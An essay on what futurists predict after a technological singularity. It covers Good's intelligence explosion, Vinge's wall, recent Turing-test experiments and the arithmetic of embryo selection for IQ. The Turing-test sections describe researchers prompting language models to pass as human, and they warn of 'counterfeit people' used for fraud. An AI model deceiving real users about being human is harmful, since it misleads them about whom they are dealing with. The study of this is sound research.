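# Futures predicted for a world after the technological singularity: conversing machines, enhanced intelligence, automated labour and mind uploading

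## What a singularity is and what is expected to follow it

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to predict. Futurists borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which an otherwise smooth description breaks down, such as the centre of a black hole. Of their many predictions about what will follow the technological singularity, the four most common are machines that converse like people, people made more intelligent, machines that do all the work, and minds copied into computers.

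The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technological progress, in a 1950s conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later recorded. Von Neumann thought that accelerating technology was leading humanity towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but he was thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman machines. Later writers gave the word three other meanings, and people who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it.

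### An explosion, a wall and a curve

The oldest of the three is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

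The weak point in Good's argument is the repetition. Suppose a machine needs one month to make itself 1% smarter, and each further 1% is exactly as hard. Each step then takes slightly less time than the last, because the machine is smarter. The times form a geometric series that adds up to 101 months, so in theory an endless number of improvements fits into less than nine years. If each step is also 1% harder than the one before, the two effects cancel, every step takes a month, and intelligence doubles about every six years. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in 1998, arguing that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, and that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up progress in computer chips. Which case holds depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, and Good's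 argument does not settle that.

The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on what AI improves. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve its own software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the production loop requires building new factories.

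The second meaning is a limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while humans test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster again would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge noticed that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Superhuman intelligence was essential to his idea. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

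In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps with the next. He expects the singularity by about 2045, when progress will be so fast that it permanently transforms human life. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Kurzweil also predicted a different outcome, in which people escape the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers.

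In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussions of the singularity into schools along these same lines and argued, correctly, that the schools conflict. People who trust a smooth curve of progress can predict when future developments will happen. Good's intelligence explosion would break that curve, and Vinge's wall would prevent anyone from foreseeing the developments it was supposed to predict.

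The difference matters in practice because several technology leaders announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Kahn lists Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of "the foothills". Stripe's evidence included a doubling in the number of companies formed through one of its products, which is fast change but has little to do with Good's loop or Vinge's wall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a stronger case in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He quoted Vinge's definition and pointed to AI systems that solve long-standing mathematical problems and contribute to their own development. An intelligence explosion would probably look like this at its start, but so would a long period in which AI helps its human designers a great deal without ever completing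 Good's loop.

### Vinge's four routes

Good thought only of machines. Vinge described four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
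4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, whose steady progress was Vinge's main reason for expecting the singularity within thirty years. He grouped the network and interface routes under intelligence amplification, which means making people more capable thinkers. The term now also covers the biological route. In 1993 he thought amplification "a much easier road" than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. The routes can also help one another. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* points out that people with better brain interfaces could design better computers, which could in turn design better interfaces.

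Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are human-level minds that run faster, from "strongly" superhuman minds, which are better in kind. Speed alone does not produce a strongly superhuman mind, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. A copy of a person's mind on a fast computer would be weakly superhuman at once, but it would still have that person's limits.

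### What people expect to follow

Predictions go beyond conversing machines, enhanced intelligence, automated labour and mind uploading. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, Vinge (1993) also raised the prospect of immortality, but wrote that a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that did grow might have little in common with the person it began as. Other futurists expect molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble goods molecule by molecule, or the settlement of space by whatever intelligence becomes dominant.

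Conversation, enhancement, automated work and copied minds probably recur in predictions because all four concern minds, and superhuman intelligence sets the singularity apart from other rapid change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that molecular manufacturing would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence. Vinge agreed, because he thought the design problems would grow so complex that progress would level off. The four also start from things that already exist in some form, so writers can describe them by extending the present, which nobody can do with the aims of a strongly superhuman mind.

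Futurists have variously described each of the four outcomes as a sign that the singularity is near, a cause of it and a result of it. Vinge treated automated labour as a sign. He wrote in 1993 that people would see automation take over "higher and higher level jobs" as the singularity approached, and in 1998 he specified that the sign would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, where workers do not simply move to new sectors. Enhanced intelligence would be a cause if a drug, a gene or an implant made some people superhumanly intelligent, because those people would set off the singularity themselves, without a thinking machine. Mind uploading is a result in *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence and then go far beyond it, with the copying of human minds into robots coming later.

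The same development can be a sign, a cause or a result of the singularity. Fluent conversation is a sign for anyone who accepts the reasoning behind the Turing test, in which a judge, chatting by text, tries to tell a machine from a person. Alan Turing made conversation part of the cause in a 1951 remark quoted by Transpolitica, which said that thinking machines would "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" and would soon outstrip people. In Good's account it is a result, because the finished machine explains to its makers how to control it. Automated labour is a cause when the labour is AI research, and a result if Good's machine is the last invention that people need to make.

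In 1993, Vinge already saw enhanced intelligence as an early sign of the singularity. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. Kurzweil sees enhanced intelligence as the end of the whole process. Copied minds could also come first or last. Bostrom suggested that if AI software proved very hard to write, the first superintelligences might be copies of outstanding human brains running at high speed. A copy running at ordinary speed would be no more than human, but it would show that a mind can run on a computer and so be a sign of what was coming.

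The evidence needed for a predicted outcome depends on whether it is supposed to be a cause, a result or a sign of the singularity. A cause must be achievable by human science alone. A result need not be, so its defenders can always answer a technical objection by saying that a superintelligence will find the method. Signs are the easiest to check, but also the easiest to read too much into. Vinge described one in 1998. He feared that software might become too complex for anyone to manage, and said that a turn from deterministic engineering to unpredictable, "biological" methods would suggest that progress was getting past that barrier. Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming line by line, fit his description well. Their success removes one reason to doubt that a singularity will happen, but it does not show that one is under way.

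### Predicting past a limit to prediction

If we can't see past the singularity, predicting what follows it seems contradictory. Vinge's critics raised this objection with him. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes how he invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list.

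Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans, who have general language and some science of minds, should be able to grasp the outline of a more capable mind. Bostrom objected that if life after the singularity were truly unknowable, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good outcome, since no present action would have foreseeable effects on it. He thought that we could infer a good deal about what the first superintelligence would do from the values of the people who built it. The physicist Michael Nielsen said that prediction only requires treating some futures as more probable than others, and that physics already rules some out. For example, even a superintelligence could almost certainly not send signals faster than light.

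Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, not to suggest that anything would become infinite. He still had a hunch that the strong claim was true, but he had also come to find a more level-headed view plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and merely have extraordinarily good intuition. He said he enjoyed speculating about such minds, and that if the change came slowly, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

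In Vinge's account, we cannot foresee the details of a superhuman world, especially what its strongest minds would want and how they would think. We can still reason about the path to that world, the limits set by physics, and the behaviour of minds that are human apart from their speed. Predictions about the four outcomes are more reliable the closer they stay to these three subjects.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman minds and a world hard to imagine could arrive over a billion years. Vinge was proposing that the minds would arrive within decades and remake the world within a few years after that. Hanson understood Vinge to argue that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, and he cited two facts against this. Progress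 had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century while the world economy's growth rate rose little. The second fact has lost some of its force now that computers do research as well as calculate for researchers, but Hanson is still right that a prediction can be correct about what will happen and badly wrong about how soon.

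The same four questions therefore apply to each of the four outcomes. Is it possible in principle, or does some law of nature or fact about minds rule it out? Is the obstacle missing knowledge, missing equipment, cost, or people's unwillingness to allow it? When do forecasters expect it, and how accurate have their earlier dates been? Does it need superintelligence first? An outcome that needs superintelligence can be no more likely than superintelligence itself, but the others could happen without a singularity, and may already have happened.

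## Machines that converse like people

Conversation is the easiest of the four outcomes to check, because Alan Turing described a test for it in 1950. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing adapted the test from a parlour game in which players guess from written answers which of two people is the woman. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

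Turing wanted to replace the question "can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. Typed messages hide a machine's appearance, which has nothing to do with thinking, but still let the judge ask about chess, arithmetic, poetry or anything else. To pass, a machine would therefore have to match people in almost every subject that can be discussed in writing. Turing argued that nobody would then have grounds to call the person intelligent but not the machine.

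Futurists adopted this argument and added a date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Ray Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". If passing did indicate this, Good's intelligence explosion would be within reach, since a machine with every human ability could also do AI research.

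Early chatbots gave reasons for doubt. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by following simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question, yet some users credited it with human qualities. In 2014 contest organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil was unimpressed and posted a transcript of his own chat with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

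### GPT-4.5 against real people

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided the first strong evidence that a machine could pass. Earlier experiments with language models had mostly used a simpler format, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In one of them, judges took GPT-4o for a person 77% of the time, but a judge who calls everyone human would also produce a high score. Jones and Bergen returned to Turing's three-party design, in which the judge talks to both a person and a machine and has to choose which is human.

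The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI for up to five minutes, then picked the human and gave a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

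OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played with two different prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules of the Turing test, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games and Llama in 56%. With the plain prompt, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama.

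Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. A machine passes at 50%, but it would also score 50% if every judge guessed at random. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, so the judges could tell a person from a weak machine. GPT-4o, which had only the plain prompt, won 21%, no better than ELIZA.

Five minutes is short for a conversation. The journal version of the work, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a 15-minute experiment. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The experiment had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, which nobody could end early. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

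| AI and prompt | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The table gives the share of games in which judges took the AI for the human. GPT-4.5's result is the most secure, because it was well above 50% in both groups. Llama's 45% among the students is less convincing, because over 108 games either pure guessing or a modest ability to spot the machine could produce that figure. The students identified every AI more often than the Prolific judges did, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and current slang, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

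### Finnish, pictures and video

Both of these groups chatted in English, the language most common in models' training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. They preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance. Each judge sent a typed question to both another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, then compared the two answers before asking the next question. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions on average.

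The prediction failed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the result is compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time, so it is weaker evidence than the American experiments. The software also gave ChatGPT the length of the human's answer so that judges could not identify the machine by length, which may have helped it.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. ChatGPT was usually the one writing colloquially, which the judges did not know it could do.

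In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks: captioning images, associating words, conversing, naming the main colour in a picture, listing the objects in it, and moving one's gaze across it. In 72,191 trials, judges decided whether a response came from a human or a machine. Most of the 1,916 human judges saw one response at a time and could not ask questions, which makes this an easier test for the machines than Turing's.

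Judges recognised 66% of human contributions to conversations as human, but only 47% of machine contributions as machine-made. The average is 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages for the other five tasks ranged from 53% to 58%. The figure for eye movements probably reflects the judges' limitations more than the machines' ability, since most people don't know what a natural pattern of gaze looks like. When Zhang and colleagues laid the same eye movements over different pictures as a check, judges did no better than chance.

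A smaller, live experiment in the same study had the opposite result. Judges who could question both a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, identified the machine every time. The model struggled to talk about values and emotions, and sometimes answered awkward questions by saying it was an AI. When the team switched to a Llama model without its safeguards, judges made some mistakes, though they did better in longer conversations. Together with the effect of the persona prompt, this suggests that many models fail to pass as human because their makers trained them to be honest and helpful assistants, not because they cannot produce human-sounding text.

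Machines were also better than people at telling human text from machine text. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and it correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, compared with 67% and 46% for people. When the classifier had only as many examples as people received in a training session, people identified captions more accurately. The models' text therefore still differed from human text in ways that most readers missed, and a pass showed only that people had not noticed the differences.

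Such tests are no longer limited to text. Zhang Mengran (2026), in *First to Pass the "Video Turing Test"*, reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that 26 of 54 people took an AI from the video company Tavus for a human after a one-minute video call. Only 2.4% of people had taken the company's previous system for a human. The call was very short and the company ran the test itself, but the AI had to get facial expressions, interruptions and timing right as well as words.

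### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

Kurzweil foresaw that people would argue about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are much stricter than those of any experiment described so far. A committee, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose, appoints three judges and three human "foils" who compete with the computer. Every judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a full session has at least three trials. The computer has to clear two hurdles:

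1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three foils.

A computer could therefore fool every judge and still lose, if it seemed less human than the people beside it.

The bet was still open in October 2025. At that time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under these rules before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). None of the later experiments would settle the bet. Jones and Bergen's longest chats were an eighth as long as one of the bet's interviews, and their judges were ordinary participants with nothing at stake. Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ray Kurzweil*) that he did not think 15 minutes was enough.

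It is unclear how much the extra time would help the judges. In the five-minute games, judges did better against Llama when the game ran longer, and Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of exchanges. Prolific judges also picked the human over Llama more often in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute ones (44% versus 35%), but still did no better than guessing. The judges' expertise may matter more than time. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI specialists recognised machine responses more often than other people did, although Jones and Bergen saw no benefit from participants' self-reported knowledge of language models.

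### Does a good imitation show intelligence?

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had expected them to probe the intellect. Judges most often cited writing style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, as the reason for their choice. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic and they thought an AI would be polite.

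Critics can fairly object that a machine might win on such cues alone. Jones and Bergen reply that the three-party design prevents this, because a machine that scores 50% has seemed more human than half of the people it faced, and superficial tricks would not be enough for that. The Finnish results count against this reply. If judges believe that only humans write casually, a machine that writes more casually than its human rival has an advantage in a direct comparison. The design stops a machine from passing because a judge calls everyone human, but it cannot correct a false belief that the judges share.

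Intelligence can even make a machine easier to identify. Judges were among their most accurate when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something that an AI would know. Turing had anticipated this and supposed that a machine would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". GPT-4.5's scores support him. The persona prompt raised its win rate from 36% to 73% without improving its reasoning, so the increase must reflect something other than intelligence.

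The need for a prompt raises the question of whether the humans who wrote it deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen point out that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would fail trivially by saying that it is an AI. Bergen nevertheless thought that the models might be worse at working out how to seem human than at doing it. Segersven and Henttonen have since weakened that point by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, which were to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid balanced arguments. The model passed when it followed them.

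Two philosophers objected that even perfect imitation would not amount to thinking. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine with a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would pass the Turing test by looking up answers, with no more intelligence than a jukebox. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a machine's answers and how it produces them.

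No real machine could work this way. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. If English carries about one bit of information per character, a common estimate, there are roughly 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible messages of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build a table with replies to every plausible opening message from a judge. Any machine that passes has to construct replies to new messages. Block is right that conversation and intelligence differ, but his example does not describe GPT-4.5, which must have some general method for producing good replies.

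In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, John Searle assumed that the machine has a general method for producing replies. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside take the replies for those of a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rule, need not understand anything either. The usual reply is that the person is one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have debated the argument ever since.

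Segersven and Henttonen offer the more practical reply that talking like a member of a group is more than surface mimicry, because it takes unwritten knowledge that people normally pick up by living in the group. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their own experiment shows the limits of this reply, however, because ChatGPT succeeded partly through judges misreading the signs. In a Turing test about rock climbing that they cite, a model handled the slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

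The dispute over understanding matters less for predictions about the singularity than it seems. Good's loop needs machines that can design better machines, and it would run just as fast if those machines understood nothing in Searle's sense. It is more useful to ask how well passing the Turing test predicts a machine's other abilities.

### A pass without a singularity

Passing the Turing test proved to be much weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing and Kurzweil expected. In 2025, models that could pass for people in a short chat still could not do most of the paid work that people do. Turing's argument relied on judges being free to ask about anything, but a machine only has to handle the questions they actually ask, and judges making small talk for a few minutes test very little of what a person can do.

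Conversation also came early because of how engineers built these models. Kurzweil expected programs to think like people once scientists had reverse-engineered the brain. Language models instead learned from enormous quantities of human writing, so producing text like a person's is close to what they are trained to do. This required neither a superintelligence nor a complete theory of the human mind. Questions about human experience were among the least effective that judges asked, probably because so many people have written about falling in love or feeling the wind on their face.

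Some consequences also arrived without the singularity. Jones and Bergen warn of "counterfeit people", systems that could take over jobs consisting of brief exchanges, stand in for friends and partners, or deceive people for money and votes. Jones called the Turing test "a game about lying" for the models. Tavus has restricted its video system to a small group of trusted testers because callers could easily mistake it for a person. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system.

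Fluent conversation is therefore poor evidence that a singularity is near, and judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only about one game in eight. Conversation was a reasonable sign to look for when nobody could imagine a machine mastering it without the rest of human intelligence. When Jack Clark argued in 2026 that the singularity had begun, he pointed to mathematics and AI research.

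## Raising intelligence through genes and drugs

Vinge's biological route would reach the singularity through more intelligent people instead of thinking machines. American companies already sell tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and students have used stimulants as study aids for decades. Both methods can probably raise mental performance a little, but they would need to have a much larger effect soon to matter for the singularity.

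### IQ and its inheritance

An IQ test combines tasks such as defining words, completing patterns and remembering lists of numbers. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and the IQ score summarises that shared ability. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ therefore ranks people against one another rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. Scores are also noisy, differing by 8 points on average when people repeat a test after 30 days, according to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of embryo screening on a genetics blog.

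Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Studies of twins usually put the heritability of IQ at 50% or more. This does not mean that half of a person's intelligence comes from genes. The figure also changes with circumstances. If every child went to an equally good school, heritability would rise, because more of the remaining differences would come from genes.

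Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up these small effects. To build one, researchers read the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at places where people commonly differ, and estimate how much higher or lower carriers of each variant score on average. They then predict a new person's result by multiplying the number of copies of each variant the person has (0, 1 or 2) by its estimated effect, and adding up the products.

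The estimates can mislead, because a variant may be common among people who do well for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies tended to pick up genes that were frequent in well-off ethnic groups or families. Comparing siblings removes most of this error, because they share parents and a home, and each inherits a random mix of their parents' variants. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to have the higher IQ, the variants, or others inherited along with them, probably cause the difference. Embryo screening depends on this check, since embryos from one couple are siblings.

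### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. They have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases, where a prediction can be close to certain. People whose HBB genes contain a specific mutation develop sickle cell anaemia, to take the example in Porneso (2026), *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. A polygenic score gives only a tilt in the odds. The average benefit of choosing the top-scoring embryo over a random one is

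expected gain = i(n) × r × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of true genetic values among siblings. The calculation uses variances, which are standard deviations squared, because they can be added together. The variance of IQ is 15² = 225. If heritability is 50%, genes account for 112.5 of that. Half of the genetic variance, 56.25, is between siblings, because each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA. σ is the square root of 56.25, or 7.5 IQ points.

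The term i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of ten draws averages about 1.54, so the best of ten embryos should lie about 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's average.

However, parents cannot see the true genetic values, so they have to choose by the score. The gain is proportional to the correlation r between the two, which ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. With ten embryos, a perfect score would add 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points, and one with r = 0.4 would add 4.6.

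| Embryos | i(n) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

A hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, because most of the extra ones fall near the average. The perfect-score column matches the estimates of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which MIRI announced in *New Paper* (2013). They expected a single round of selection to have noticeable but not drastic effects on society over fifty years. But choosing the best of ten embryos for five generations in a row might add as many as 65 points, and doing so for ten generations as many as 130.

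### Gains with real scores

Researchers cannot measure r directly, because nobody can observe an embryo's true genetic value, but they can measure R², the share of the variance in IQ that a score accounts for. If that share is about the same within families as between them, r × σ equals 15 × √(R²/2), and the calculation no longer requires the disputed heritability figure. The r of 0.4 in the example above corresponds to an R² of 8%.

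Published estimates differ mainly in the R² they assume. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* took 33% as the ceiling for common variants, which gives a gain of about 9 points from ten embryos, but only about 3 with the best score available in 2016. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of roughly 2.5 points from the scores then available. They also found that, in real families with many children, the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest. The Infinitesimal used a ceiling of 14%, from a large study of siblings, and estimated a gain of 6 points. For existing scores it used an R² of 4.9%, which gives 3.6 points.

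The companies claim larger gains. In 2025 the start-up Herasight advertised a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics presented a model that uses about 7 million variants, and reported a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this is the difference between the highest and lowest embryos. Parents without the test would not deliberately choose the lowest, so the relevant figure is the advantage over an average embryo, which Nucleus puts at 7.2 points. With five embryos it would be 5.4.

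Nucleus's figure agrees with the formula. The company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and the model accounted for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability. For that R², the formula gives 7.1 points.

Measurement error probably explains how a real score could reach 19% when The Infinitesimal put the ceiling at 14%. UK Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck and mood affect the result a good deal. If 40% of the variance in such a test is noise, a score that accounts for 14% of the variance in results accounts for about 23% of the variance in underlying ability. Correcting for the noise is reasonable, but the corrected figure depends on how noisy the test was, and a company has an obvious interest in a generous correction.

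Even if Nucleus is right about its R², its model predicts an individual child's IQ poorly. Of two siblings, the one with the higher score would have the higher IQ in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, found that Nucleus had not shown that it could identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

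The Infinitesimal compares its 6-point gain with the 8-point difference between two tests of the same person. The comparison is fair for one family, since the parents could never tell whether the screening had worked. But it is misleading for thousands of children, because random errors cancel out in a large group while a real gain would remain. If a group's average IQ rose by 7.2 points and its spread stayed the same, the share above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 170.

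Most couples would gain less than these averages. Ten healthy embryos is optimistic, and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. No company has yet compared its predictions with the adult IQs of children whose parents chose them this way, because the oldest are still very young.

### More embryos, more rounds, more edits

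Every stronger method needs something that IVF clinics cannot yet do. The closest to being ready is in vitro gametogenesis, growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, which would end the shortage of eggs and therefore of embryos. If Nucleus's predictions are as accurate as it claims, the best of a thousand embryos would be about 15 IQ points above average.

The same technique would allow repeated embryo selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman first described this process in its present form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Each round might take six months or less. The genetic parents of any resulting child would be embryos that never developed into people.

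Japanese biologists grew mouse eggs entirely in a dish in 2016 and produced fertile mice from them, but no laboratory is known to have produced a usable human egg this way. *Iterated embryo selection* calls this the main technical obstacle and quotes an older Metaculus forecast that the first child from a lab-grown egg or sperm would be born by 2036. One difficulty is that eggs and sperm need the right chemical marks on their DNA to control which genes are active, and cells in a dish often lose or scramble these marks. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats this as a central problem for nearly all strong methods.

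The gains of 65 and 130 points that Shulman and Bostrom allowed for are also doubtful. Their calculation assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the range of existing people, which no one has tested. Much of a polygenic score rests on variants that don't affect intelligence themselves but are inherited together with ones that do. Every round of reproduction reshuffles DNA and loosens these associations, so the score would become less accurate with each round. It is also unclear what an IQ of 230 would mean, since on the normal curve nobody among the eight billion people alive would be expected to reach even 200.

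*Methods for strong human germline engineering* also covers chromosome selection, which means choosing individual chromosomes instead of whole embryos. If a laboratory could take the better of two versions of each of a child's 23 chromosome pairs, and every pair mattered equally, the expected gain with a perfect score would be 0.56 × √23 × 7.5, or about 20 points. That is more than the expected gain from choosing the best of a hundred whole embryos. But nobody can yet assemble chosen chromosomes into a healthy human embryo.

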